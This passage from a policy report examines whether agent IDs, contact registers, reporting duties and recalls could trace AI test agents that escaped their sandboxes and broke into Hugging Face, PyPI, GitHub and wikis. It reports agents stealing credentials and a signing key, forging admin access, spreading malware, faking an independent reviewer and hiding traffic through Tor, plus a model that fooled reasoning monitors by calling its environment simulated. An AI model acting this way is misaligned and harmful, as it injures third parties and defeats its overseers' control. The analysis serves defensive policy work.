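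Outside reviewers have examined only part of the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse events between 7 and 13 July. The tracing happened the following week, so the account of it comes mainly from OpenAI.

### How long the other traces took

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the three victims on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

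In one of these cases, an agent uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python packages. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it. PyPI stopped the distribution without tracing anybody, but the agent went on to use credentials it had collected from one of those computers.

The July search missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

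The same outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments in all four cases. Its tests also led to break-ins by models from three other companies:

- Meta's case became public through Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, who cited people familiar with the matter. Meta confirmed it on 5 August in a statement that Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called brief and vague. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as attributing it to the same fault as Anthropic's cases.
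- Google's models broke into three companies in May. Google knew by July, but disclosed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026).
- OpenAI disclosed in early August that one of its models had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target.

Outsiders uncovered other cases. Willison's list includes a September report by four researchers who found that OpenAI agents had spent weeks exchanging messages on public wikis. Three of the four then reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, another software library, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI agents that appear to have begun on 12 May.

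The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was much quicker. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July. Testers started reading the agent's records within minutes of the alert and found that it had tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's project on GitHub, where programmers share software. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

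| Case | Who noticed | What led to the operator | Time from the activity to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Credentials that both companies had found, then a hostname and a shared outside account | 9 days |
| OpenAI agents on public wikis, May | Outside researchers | Messages the agents had left there | About 4 months |
| Anthropic, three break-ins, the earliest in April | Anthropic | Its own test transcripts | Up to about 3 months |
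| Anthropic, fourth break-in, January | Anthropic | Its own test transcripts | About 7 months |
| Meta, date not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Google, May | Not public | Not public | 2 months or so |
| AISI's test, 25 to 28 July | AISI | Unusual traffic from its own machine | 3 days |

Anthropic took one day to find break-ins that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. AISI took minutes to find the right agent once it had an alert. In these cases, nearly all the delay came before anyone started looking, which limits how much time better tracing could have saved. Hugging Face is the main exception, because it knew about the attack but did not know who was behind it.

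### What an ID on the traffic would have changed

If every connection from OpenAI's test agents had carried a signed ID, Hugging Face could have contacted the issuer as soon as it noticed the break-in, and might have had an answer up to a week sooner. This would probably have been too late to protect Hugging Face, because the agents went from a single machine to administrator access across several of its clusters in under 13 hours, and the intrusion was over by 13 July. OpenAI would have gained more, because its hacking test was still running on 19 July, when agents took over machines in OpenAI's own network and read 956 stored secrets. A call from Hugging Face a few days earlier might have prevented that.

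But the ID might not have reached Hugging Face. The agents connected through an OpenAI package server, the container at Modal and other public web services. Each of these sends its own request to the next, so an ID on the agents' first connection would have been lost at the first relay that didn't pass it on. The agents also logged in with real Hugging Face users' credentials, 14 of which they had found in a single public dataset, so identifying the agents by those logins would have pointed to innocent people.

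Agents could also forge their IDs if they could reach the key used to sign them. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they stole the package server's signing key and used it to make themselves an administrator credential, which the server accepted. To prevent forged IDs, the company would have to keep the ID-signing key on a separate system that the agents cannot access.

In Anthropic's cases, the victims weren't looking, so an ID would have helped only if their software had automatically checked for one and raised an alarm when an AI company's test agent appeared. That would have improved detection, but each victim would have needed the software beforehand. PyPI is a more promising place for such a check because it sits between the attacker and many victims. If PyPI had required an agent ID when the account was opened, it could have told Anthropic about the malicious package on the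 day it removed the package.

Too little is public about Meta's case to say more. Google says its models ended each intrusion once they determined that the target was a real company, so with an ID the victims could have found out sooner, but there would have been little left to stop.

An ID could have served a different purpose at GitHub by exposing a deception. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes how Sinan Can Demir, a student, warned the project's owner about the malicious code. Two accounts argued with him, one of them posing as an independent reviewer. He didn't know that an AI agent was behind both, and he began to doubt his own conclusion. Labels showing that both accounts belonged to AISI's test would have immediately revealed that the reviewer wasn't independent. But the agent was pretending to be human and would have had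 no reason to label itself, so AISI would have had to impose the labels.

### Why an offline test might carry no ID

Most of these agents came from environments that their designers believed were cut off from the internet. Anthropic and Irregular both thought the machines were offline. Agents present IDs to outside services, so nobody has a reason to issue one for a test without such services. Even a company that identified all its commercial agents might therefore have left these out.

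The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The agent profile that Hadfield and colleagues propose would contain little information about a prototype still being evaluated. Testers also deliberately remove safeguards to measure what a model can do without them, which could easily remove an ID added by the same surrounding software.

A company could get around this by identifying its network instead of the agent. It would register every internet address its test machines could use, including those of machines it believes to be offline, and set its gateways to mark any traffic that gets out. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors behind Meta's and Anthropic's cases from OpenAI's case, in which agents exploited an unknown software flaw. Network identification suits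 the configuration errors best, because those agents had an open path and no need to hide their route. If traffic passed through relays, it would be identified only as far as the first one. Tor hides the original address, so AISI would have done better to block Tor.

### What a register of contacts would have changed

A simpler measure is a list of companies that run powerful agents, with a security contact at each who answers at any hour. On 16 July, Hugging Face could have sent its main clues to the companies on such a list and asked whether anyone recognised them. OpenAI would then have had reason to check its test logs for those credentials and for its own hostname. Staff at the two companies later found the match within a day of comparing notes, so asking on 16 July might have saved most of four days without any agent carrying an ID.

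Asking the right question matters as much as knowing whom to contact. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in touch on 17 July, but they were discussing whether OpenAI was a victim. A register would need a procedure for the victim to share its clues and for each company to check them against its own logs. To avoid sending working passwords to a dozen firms, the victim could share cryptographic fingerprints of the stolen credentials, which match only when both sides have the same credential.

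*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI, a system that takes one report of a flaw in an AI model and sends it to everyone who needs it. A victim that doesn't know whose model attacked it could report the attack through a similar system, although at launch FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations.

A register of companies running agents would have done little for Anthropic's victims, who didn't know they had been attacked. It wouldn't have helped Anthropic find them either, because it wouldn't list every business that an agent might break into. By 30 July, Anthropic still hadn't reached the third victim. GitHub might have used a register, since it suspended one of the AISI agent's accounts during the test and the agent appealed. But GitHub would have needed some kind of ID to know to call AISI.

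### What a duty to search and report would have changed

Requiring companies to search test logs regularly would probably have shortened more of these cases than requiring IDs would. If Anthropic had run its July search every week, it could have found the April break-in within days. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That alert could have prevented the attack if somebody had acted on it. But OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and its staff had already let a test continue after an alert in June.

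Anthropic's first search missed the January case because it overlooked a set of transcripts from machines with internet access. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the PyPI attack because the model kept writing that its surroundings were a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. It is harder for a model's reasoning to mislead a search for outside network addresses. Anthropic's wider search began with such signs and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for closer review by an AI model.

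Instance-level IDs would help with this work inside a company, even if no outsider ever saw them. Many of OpenAI's test agents had shared one credential for the package server. With a separate ID for each instance, an investigator could go from a suspicious connection straight to the transcript of the agent that made it.

Reporting also leads others to search. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, and Wikimedia's search followed the researchers' report about other wikis. Google did not disclose its cases for at least a month and a half, on the grounds that its models had done no harm and had stopped when they discovered that the targets were real. Google may be right about the harm, but its silence left other companies without a warning about a similar weakness in their own tests. In a letter on Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for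 federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure before "a more consequential incident".

### The SAFE proposal

Industry responded with the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed in draft on 4 August. The alliance has more than 120 member organisations, including the chip company Nvidia and the security company CrowdStrike. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Hugging Face among the contributors to the draft. SAFE is modelled on an aviation system run by NASA, to which people can report safety problems voluntarily and in confidence.

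Under the draft, members would report any case in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, as well as certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

- as soon as possible, notify the organisations affected;
- within 72 hours, notify customers of a credible exposure of their data;
- within four business days, send SAFE a confidential report;
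- within 30 days, publish a preliminary account where appropriate;
- within 90 days, report on what has been fixed.

Members would also preserve the prompts, the agent's actions, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. The last three matter for tracing, since credentials and an account connected OpenAI to Hugging Face. An Nvidia executive compared the software around an agent, which can record everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder.

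The deadlines would have made little difference to Anthropic, which published its first three cases four business days after finding them. Google would have had to send a confidential report by early August, and could not have avoided this by pointing to its models' restraint. The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that believing an environment was simulated doesn't remove the duty to report.

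SAFE is limited because only members have these duties, and membership is voluntary. It offers no legal protection to a company that reports something embarrassing, so the companies with the most to report may have the least reason to join. Its deadlines also can't help with a break-in that nobody has noticed, like Anthropic's in January. Adding a duty to search logs at fixed intervals would address that.

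### Recalling agents that share a fault

In the Irregular cases, one supplier was involved in failures at four AI companies. Agents in everyday use are more likely to have a model version in common. Thousands of honest users' agents could then make the same mistake at about the same time, even if no agent had escaped and no one had attacked anything.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 400,000 agents at 60 deployers switch to a new version of a model. The version has a fault that makes agents repeat a payment whenever a bank's website responds slowly. A recall by identifier could proceed as follows:

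1. Banks notice the duplicate payments and report the agents' IDs to a registry.
2. The registry looks for what the failing agents have in common. It finds that 30% of all registered agents use the new version, but 95% of the failing ones do.
3. The registry compares failure rates. Relative to their numbers, agents on the new version fail (0.95 ÷ 0.30) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.70), or about 44, times as often as the others.
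4. It suspends payments for agents on that version. Only 20,000 of the 400,000 have permission to pay, and the rest can carry on booking appointments and answering emails.
5. Deployers go back to the old version, and the registry lifts the suspension.

The agent profile in Hadfield and colleagues' design would hold most of the information this recall needs, but the registry would also need a duty to look for patterns, and deployers would have to keep the profiles current. OpenAI, for example, changed GPT-4 without updating its system card. If a deployer does the same with an agent profile, the recall misses agents that have switched to the recalled model and may stop others that no longer use it.

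For a hosted model, the provider can more simply withdraw the new version or send requests to the old one. This doesn't require agent IDs or checks by banks. It is less precise, because the provider may not know which of its customers' agents can make payments, but temporarily returning all 400,000 agents to last week's version may do little harm.

Even when a company shuts down its own agents, it can stop only those it knows are running. AISI stopped its test within an hour, but it had 122 runs to deal with. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version that it had missed. It is now building tools to halt tests by workload, type of agent or task, which is in effect a recall by identifier inside one company. An OpenAI executive quoted in Willison's list said that,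 after a breach involving Medicare, the company added monitoring that lets staff intervene immediately when a model in training goes online without permission.

Identifiers would add most when no single party can shut down all the affected agents. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, but banks could refuse agents whose profiles list the faulty version. The same applies when the fault is in a plug-in or other tool shared by agents running on many different models.

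A fault that spreads through messages is a harder case. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who points out that OpenAI's agents left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages and that these changed what other agents did. If personal agents passed on harmful instructions by email in the same way, any agent that had read the message would be affected, whatever its version. A recall by version would then stop many healthy agents and miss some infected ones. The registry would need records of which agents had communicated, which an ordinary ID doesn't provide.

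Speed may matter more than precision. If each of the 20,000 paying agents sends a duplicate $500 payment every ten seconds, the duplicates will total more than $1 billion in under 17 minutes. A bank that updates its list of suspended IDs once an hour would act too late, as human investigators did in the 2010 stock market crash. A provider might withdraw the version in time if somebody were watching. The bank's own spending cap would take effect sooner than either.

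## Can identification help against agents that do not carry it?

Recalling agents by identifier works only on agents that have one, and the people behind the most dangerous agents have the least reason to get one. Critics can therefore object that IDs would burden law-abiding users and miss everyone else. Pearson concedes the same problem with a registration scheme for ownerless agents.

Supporters reply that IDs can help even against agents that lack them. Once nearly all honest agents carry an ID, a missing one is suspicious, and services can refuse or slow down any agent that doesn't present one. In the scam-call case, Chan and colleagues suggest that the telephone company require an ID before providing a line. The scammer would then have to show an ID, steal one, or find another telephone company.

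### Agents whose users have no say

With some hosted agents, the provider decides whether the agent carries an ID, not the user, as the objection assumes. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent browses from a virtual computer that OpenAI runs, and OpenAI digitally signs every request the agent sends to a website (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*). A scammer who uses the agent therefore can't choose to send unsigned requests.

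The scammer can avoid this by paying for access to a hosted model and running the rest of the agent on a laptop. Requests to websites then come from the laptop without the provider's signature, although the provider can still see what the scammer asks the model to do. With an open-weight model, there is no provider. The objection is therefore weak for people who misuse finished products but much stronger for people who can assemble their own agents, who are probably also more dangerous.

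### What a service can infer from a missing ID

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how suspicious a missing ID should be. Let *m* be the share of agents that are malicious and *c* the share of honest agents that carry an ID, and suppose that no malicious agent carries one. The chance that an agent without an ID is malicious is

*m* ÷ (*m* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *c*))

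In a population of a million agents, 1,000 (0.1%) might be malicious and carry no ID. If half of the 999,000 honest agents carry IDs, 499,500 don't, and only 0.2% of the agents without IDs are malicious. If 99% of honest agents carry IDs, 9,990 don't, and the malicious share rises to 9%. At 99.9%, only 999 honest agents lack IDs, and the malicious share is 50%.

Supporters are therefore right in principle that a missing ID is a warning sign, but it is weak evidence until nearly all legitimate agents carry IDs. Raising that share from zero to 50% only doubles the odds that an unidentified agent is malicious, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% multiplies them by ten.

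Whether a business should act on the suspicion depends on what it stands to lose. A shop that earns $5 on an honest sale and loses $2,000 on a fraud should turn a customer away once the chance of fraud passes about 0.25%. At 50% coverage the shop should still serve agents without IDs, and at 99% it should refuse them. If it refuses them at 50%, it loses half of its honest agent customers, so few businesses will want to go first.

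People planning a mass attack are much rarer than fraudsters. Suppose they run one agent in ten million. Even if 99.9% of agents carried an ID, an agent without one would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being theirs, so investigators could not follow up every such agent. Refusing service could still be worthwhile, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 billion in damage is an expected loss of $100,000 per agent served. But most of that loss would fall on strangers rather than on the business deciding whether to give up its $5. Businesses have their own reasons to demand IDs to prevent fraud, but they would probably need a legal requirement to demand them to prevent catastrophes.

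### Humans, ordinary software and stolen IDs

The calculation so far assumes that the service knows its visitor is an agent. But on most websites humans and agents use the same interface, and humans don't carry agent IDs either. Suppose that one honest human visits for every agent and that the service can't tell them apart. The million humans then count as visitors without an ID. The table shows the result, and what happens if the service can recognise agents but half of the malicious ones carry stolen or borrowed IDs.

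| Honest agents with an ID | Chance that an agent without an ID is malicious | The same, with one indistinguishable human per agent | The same, without humans, if half of malicious agents have IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 9% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% | 33% |

The humans weaken the argument far more than the stolen IDs do. With humans included, even if every honest agent had an ID, the chance would be only 0.1%, no higher than for an agent picked at random. Ordinary software weakens the argument further. Chan and colleagues point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that conventional programs have no IDs, and that extending an ID system to all of them could be infeasible.

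The rough guess of one human per agent isn't far from what Cloudflare, which carries and protects the traffic of more than a fifth of the web, measures. Automated traffic made up 57.5% of web-page requests in June 2026, according to a Cloudflare figure cited by PPC Land, a marketing news site. Bots made 35.5% of all web requests in the third quarter, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also uses Cloudflare's data. Both figures count requests, not visitors, and many of the bots are crawlers that collect pages for search engines or AI training.

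Stolen IDs could also make a service less safe than before if it relaxes its other checks for identified agents, an effect the table leaves out. If half of the malicious agents carry IDs, having an ID only lowers an agent's chance of being malicious from 0.1% to 0.05%.

American telephone calls provide a partial test of the assumption that wrongdoers carry no ID. By TransNexus's figures, under half of all calls arrive signed, yet about two-thirds of the suspicious calls that investigators traced were signed at their source. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some calls lose their signatures on the way. Still, the assumption is clearly false for telephone calls, and the figures provide no evidence that an unsigned call is more likely to be bad.

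### How many agents declare themselves

Staufer and colleagues give the best count of current practice. They examined 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, working from public documents and from correspondence with the companies, without testing the agents. They found that:

- 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI;
- 7 published stable names and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them;
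- 6 explicitly used browser names and network addresses like those of human visitors;
- 1, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

A missing document doesn't prove that an agent is hiding. The Index counts products, so an agent with millions of users counts the same as one with a few thousand. It also leaves out internal tools and most small projects, and it wouldn't include an agent that someone built to commit a crime.

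Signing has spread since then. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (April 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business AWS and Cloudflare itself as companies that sign requests from their platforms. They use Web Bot Auth, where the operator signs part of each request with a private key and the website checks the signature against a published public key. The signature identifies the platform but doesn't by itself identify the instance or the user.

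*The Internet has a second audience* (Cloudflare, 2026) reports that over half of the traffic reaching sites on Cloudflare's network is automated and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that more than a third of crawler activity comes from bots that mix several purposes, such as search and AI training. Even if such a bot identifies itself honestly, a website may be unable to tell why it is visiting. Cloudflare's traffic figures for 2026 don't show what share of agents identify themselves.

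The security company DataDome estimates that four in five agents fail to identify themselves properly and that four in five websites don't check. DataDome sells protection against bots, so its estimates may be biased. If they are right, identification by the other 20% of agents would raise the chance that an unidentified agent is malicious from 0.1% to about 0.125%. DataDome also counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of one of Meta's agents. Signatures would expose these impersonations, but only at sites that check them.

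Some undeclared agents have no harmful purpose. According to Cloudflare, large operators identify themselves because reliable access is worth the loss of anonymity, while others avoid it because they expect websites to block them, want privacy, or act for individual users. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser agent did not identify itself. The maker of another agent, Browser Use, advertises that the agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". These are commercial disputes over who may use a website.

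Websites can therefore make the problem worse by blocking every agent that identifies itself. Honest users then have a reason to hide their agents, so fewer agents carry IDs and websites can infer even less from a missing one. To raise coverage, websites would have to treat identified agents better than unidentified ones.

### Services that enforce the rule

In November 2026, Cloudflare published a paper on agents that run on a company's servers and visit websites for their users. Cloudflare argues that websites could once block such intermediaries and ask people to visit directly, but that this stops working when agents make up most of the traffic (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Cloudflare does not say when that might happen.

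The paper also describes a more selective tool, the "Hashed User ID", a code that stands for one account. Thousands of customers may share one company's agent, and a website can otherwise identify only the agent. With the code, the website can block a single abusive customer and keep serving the others. This reduces the downside of requiring IDs, because the website no longer has to choose between tolerating an abuser and losing everyone who uses the same agent.

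Even a service that checks IDs must keep watching what agents do. Lee and Elmore write in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that Cloudflare calls a bot "Verified" if it declares itself honestly and doesn't abuse the trust it has earned. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced ongoing checks on whether these bots obey a site's rules, such as a request to slow down, and a bot that breaks them can lose its status.

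Partial enforcement does more against fraud than against a single large attack. If half of all banks refuse undeclared agents, a fraud ring loses half of its targets. An attacker who needs only one telephone line can keep looking until a company provides it. If 20 companies each have an independent 90% chance of checking properly, the chance that all 20 do is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, so the attacker would probably find one that doesn't. Refusal works better when an attacker needs something that few suppliers sell, which is why proposals often single out sellers of synthetic DNA and large amounts of computing power.

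### Separate channels for agents

A service could also give agents a separate route that keeps their traffic apart from other traffic, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls an agent channel. The channel could be a software interface built for agents, or something deeper in the network, such as a block of internet addresses that only agents use. A bank that expects only agents on its channel can require an ID from every visitor there.

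A channel would also help in an emergency. If a harmful message spread from agent to agent, the bank could close the agent channel and keep serving humans. If the faulty payment agents were recalled, it could close the channel without knowing which version each agent was running. But this would stop only the agents that use the channel, and Chan and colleagues accept that too few might use it.

The service could attract agents by making the channel faster and easier to use than the human website, and by putting tight limits on the website. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that this might be urgent, because agents still struggled with websites designed for people and would have less reason to use a separate channel as they improved. Agents can now use such websites, so the channel has to offer other advantages, such as higher limits or lower prices.

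*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a file called `agents.txt`, in which a website would list separate rules for different kinds of agent. A personal agent might get 100,000 tokens (small pieces of text) a day, a subscriber's agent unlimited access, and a crawler that collects training data only what its licence allows. The server would choose which rule to apply from information the agent sends about itself. The paper's sample file includes a rule that denies access to malicious bots, but no malicious bot will identify itself as one, so the website would have to detect them some other way.

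### Telling humans from agents

Both the Bayesian argument and the separate channel depend on keeping undeclared agents from passing as humans. The traditional tool is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. *FP-Agent* (2026), a paper on recognising agents that browse the web, notes that these agents can solve the puzzles using their language models' reasoning. Many of them also run inside an ordinary browser, so neither the browser's name nor the network address distinguishes them from a person.

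Watching behaviour gives better evidence. Cloudflare's Precursor system runs code in the visitor's browser and tracks signals such as the rhythm of cursor movements throughout a visit. In one day it made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones (roughly, websites). Lee and Elmore report that suspicious behaviour often starts in the middle of a visit, and that control often passes from human to agent and back. For example, a person might browse an online shop and then leave the payment to an AI assistant, and a test at the start of the visit would miss the handover.

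In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that websites can no longer distinguish humans, legitimate agents and scrapers. This is slightly overstated for sites with good detection software, but even good software makes many errors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of undeclared agents and wrongly flags 1% of humans. Suppose also that a site is visited by a million humans and a million agents, that 1,000 of the agents are malicious and undeclared, and that 99.9% of the honest agents carry identification. The detector flags 900 malicious agents, 899 honest agents and 10,000 people. A flagged visitor has a 7.6% chance of being a malicious agent, compared with 0.1% for undeclared visitors as a whole, but most of the visitors the site would turn away are human.

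Another approach is to let humans prove that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted issuer, such as a government, give each person no more than one credential. The holder could then show a website that they have a credential without revealing who they are, and websites couldn't combine their records to track one person. These credentials would need near-complete coverage, as agent IDs do. In the example with 99.9% agent coverage, if 95% of humans used credentials, a visitor with neither a credential nor an agent ID would have about a 2% chance of being a malicious agent. If 99.9% of humans used them, the chance would be 33%.

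Personhood credentials do more against mass fake accounts than against a lone attacker. A credential proves that a person exists, but not that the person is the one using it, because its owner can hand it to an agent, sell it or lose it to a thief. Limiting each person to one credential still helps against spam. A spammer who wants 10,000 accounts would need credentials from 10,000 people, while somebody planning one attack may need only their own.

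Cloudflare prefers that visitors prove good behaviour without proving their identity. In Privacy Pass, an issuer gives a browser a token after a check such as a solved puzzle, and the browser can present it to a website without revealing who earned it. Cloudflare's network already handles billions of these tokens a day. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft internet standard, would extend the approach to bots, showing a website only that a bot belongs to some accepted group. Cloudflare is also working with browser makers on a system called PACT. TechSpot (2026) likens it to a reusable CAPTCHA result, except that PACT tests whether a site should welcome the traffic, human or automated.

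Such tokens can help a service decide whom to admit, but they make tracing harder. Cloudflare says a system can have only two of three properties, which are being decentralised, anonymous and accountable. If nobody can link a token to an earlier visit, the police can't trace it to a principal after an attack. With the current tokens, if a holder starts misbehaving after using the first of a batch of 100, the issuer can't cancel the rest. The workshop's registry would still allow tracing to the principal, but people would have to trust the registry with their secrets.

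Cloudflare also warns that a system built to prove one thing can be made to prove others. A website that now accepts a solved puzzle might later require a recent phone or an account with Apple or Google, shutting out people who have neither. As IDs become common enough for a missing one to be meaningful, life also gets harder for honest people who don't have one.

### Ships and drones that don't broadcast

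Ships are one of the few kinds of vehicle for which researchers have measured how many stay outside a tracking system. Many ships carry a radio transmitter for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity and position. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo et al., *Nature*, 2024) compares AIS positions with vessels detected in satellite images to find ships missing from public AIS records. The radar and optical images, taken from 2017 to 2021, cover the coastal waters where most industrial activity at sea takes place. Machine-learning models detected the vessels and estimated which were fishing.

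Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessel activity did not appear in public tracking. Many of the missing vessels were not required to broadcast, so these figures do not measure lawbreaking. International rules require AIS on ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, but countries set their own rules for fishing boats.

Coverage of the fishing fleet was about 26%, so by Bayes' rule, silence would multiply the odds that a boat was illegal by only about 1.35, even if every illegal boat kept silent. Coverage of transport and energy vessels was 70% to 79%, so on the same assumption, silence would multiply the odds by three to five. A coastguard can learn more from silence by first working out which ships must broadcast and then looking for silent ones among those. Likewise, a website would learn more from a missing ID if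 the law required one for a particular act, such as opening a bank account, than if some agents tended to carry one.

Because of the missing ships, public AIS data also suggested that Europe and Asia had similar amounts of fishing, whereas satellite data showed that about 70% of fishing vessels were in Asia and about 10% in Europe. A register of agents could similarly mislead regulators about where agents are, because it would mainly show those from cooperative companies.

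Satellites can detect a ship whether or not its owner cooperates, because its steel hull reflects radar. Websites have only partial substitutes. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) planted marked text on web pages and checked whether it later appeared in a chatbot's answers, which revealed which visitor had supplied the page. Some chatbots collected pages under their publicly declared names, and others under generic browser names. The method can expose a company that republishes what its software reads, but an agent that reads a page to break into the site may never reproduce the marked text.

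American drones have something closer to an agent ID. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Remote ID rule requires drones to broadcast an identifier, their position, and the position of their operator or take-off point. People nearby can receive the signal, but they need the FAA to match the identifier to a registered owner, much as the workshop design leaves that link with a registry. The FAA postponed enforcement from September 2023 to March 2024, partly because add-on transmitters were hard to get. Drones of 250 grams or less that people fly for recreation are exempt, so a drone that broadcasts no identifier may be legal.

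The number of registrations doesn't show how many drone pilots comply, because the register counts owners and aircraft, not flights. Receivers that pick up broadcasts miss silent drones, so a proper estimate needs radar or another sensor that detects both kinds. Enforcement has a more basic weakness, because a missing signal can arouse suspicion only if someone is listening for it. The US Government Accountability Office (2024), in *Drones*, found that state and local police knew little about Remote ID, and that the FAA had no timetable for a system to give them owners' details directly.

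### Limiting the action, whoever asks

A service can avoid much of this difficulty by applying its own limits, such as spending caps and fresh confirmations, to every visitor. Loosemore recommends treating a logged-in session as evidence that somebody controls the account, not as proof that a human pressed the button, and giving the customer a receipt and a way to undo the action. A bank that does this doesn't need to know whether a visitor is a person, a declared agent or an undeclared one.

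Such limits also work without anyone else's cooperation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that an agent ID is useful only if others recognise it, whereas tools for undoing an agent's actions are useful immediately, even if few organisations adopt them. PyPI didn't need to know whose agent had uploaded the malicious package before removing it.

Limits can be loose enough that honest people hardly notice them and still restrain agents, which don't tire and can do many things at once. A cap of 40 calls a day might never inconvenience a person, but it would restrain an agent built to make 10,000. Chan and colleagues suggest limits of this kind for visitors without an ID. An honest business that needs more calls could get the cap raised by identifying its agent. The telephone company would then not need to decide whether a particular caller is human, and an undeclared agent could do no more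 on one line than a person could.

The scammer could get around the cap by opening more lines. At 40 calls each, 250 lines restore the full 10,000, so the cap works only if the company can tell that the same person is behind them. Limits on actions therefore still depend on identifying principals to some extent, though not necessarily agents. Checking customers' identities when they open an account could be enough if the company caps calls per customer instead of per line. A scammer could still evade this cap with borrowed names, but would need many of them.

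The controls that suit shopping and banking also fail against some catastrophic acts. Asking a customer for a new confirmation of an order protects them if their agent has been hijacked, but a customer who is planning an attack will give it. Reversal, which works for bank payments, is impossible once a pathogen has been released. To prevent such acts, a service has to examine orders before carrying them out and refuse some of them even when it knows exactly who the customer is.

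Agents that break in bypass the controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials and software flaws, so an ID check at the public entrance would not have stopped them. Better-protected passwords and narrower permissions would have limited what they could reach, as they would for a human intruder.

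## Would identification catch people who use agents for mass attacks?

People who use agents to break into computers can ignore the ID checks on public websites, but if they rely on a hosted model, they still need an account with its provider. That account is often more useful to investigators than an agent ID, because the provider logs what the account's owner asked for. Attackers can avoid this trail by running an open-weight model or using somebody else's access.

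### What the provider already knows

The provider of a hosted model usually has a customer's email address, payment details and network addresses, along with the prompts and the model's answers. It can notice an attack and cut off the customer without an outside service checking an ID. Within one provider's systems, an agent ID mainly saves investigators time.

An ID could add more when an attack involves several companies. Suppose an attacker uses one provider's model to scan networks, another's to write the code for breaking in, and a third's to sort the stolen files. Each provider sees only part of the attack, but they could link the parts if all three had recorded the same ID. With the workshop's pairwise identifiers, which differ from provider to provider, only the registry could link them, and even the registry couldn't if the attacker had registered under three borrowed names. Providers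 can already do some of this matching by exchanging the payment details and network addresses of customers they ban.

Sub-agents cause a similar problem within a single provider. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to run a personalised influence campaign, and the agent creates a separate sub-agent for each person it targets. Each sub-agent's work may look harmless. If their IDs link back to the agent that created them, an investigator who finds one can find the others, and the provider can shut them all down. Hadfield and colleagues want IDs to record which agent created which, even for agents that exist for only 20 milliseconds.

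Links between sub-agents could also help a provider detect an attack before anyone complains. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is an attacker, and an attacker is 1.2 times as likely as an honest customer to request each small task in an attack. The provider learns almost nothing from a single task. Fifty linked tasks, if independent, multiply the odds by 1.2<sup>50</sup>, or about 9,100, and raise the chance that the customer is an attacker to about 48%. In practice the tasks aren't independent, because honest security testers also scan a network, try passwords and then write up the results. The links are therefore much less useful for detecting an attacker who poses as a security tester.

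### The 2025 espionage campaign
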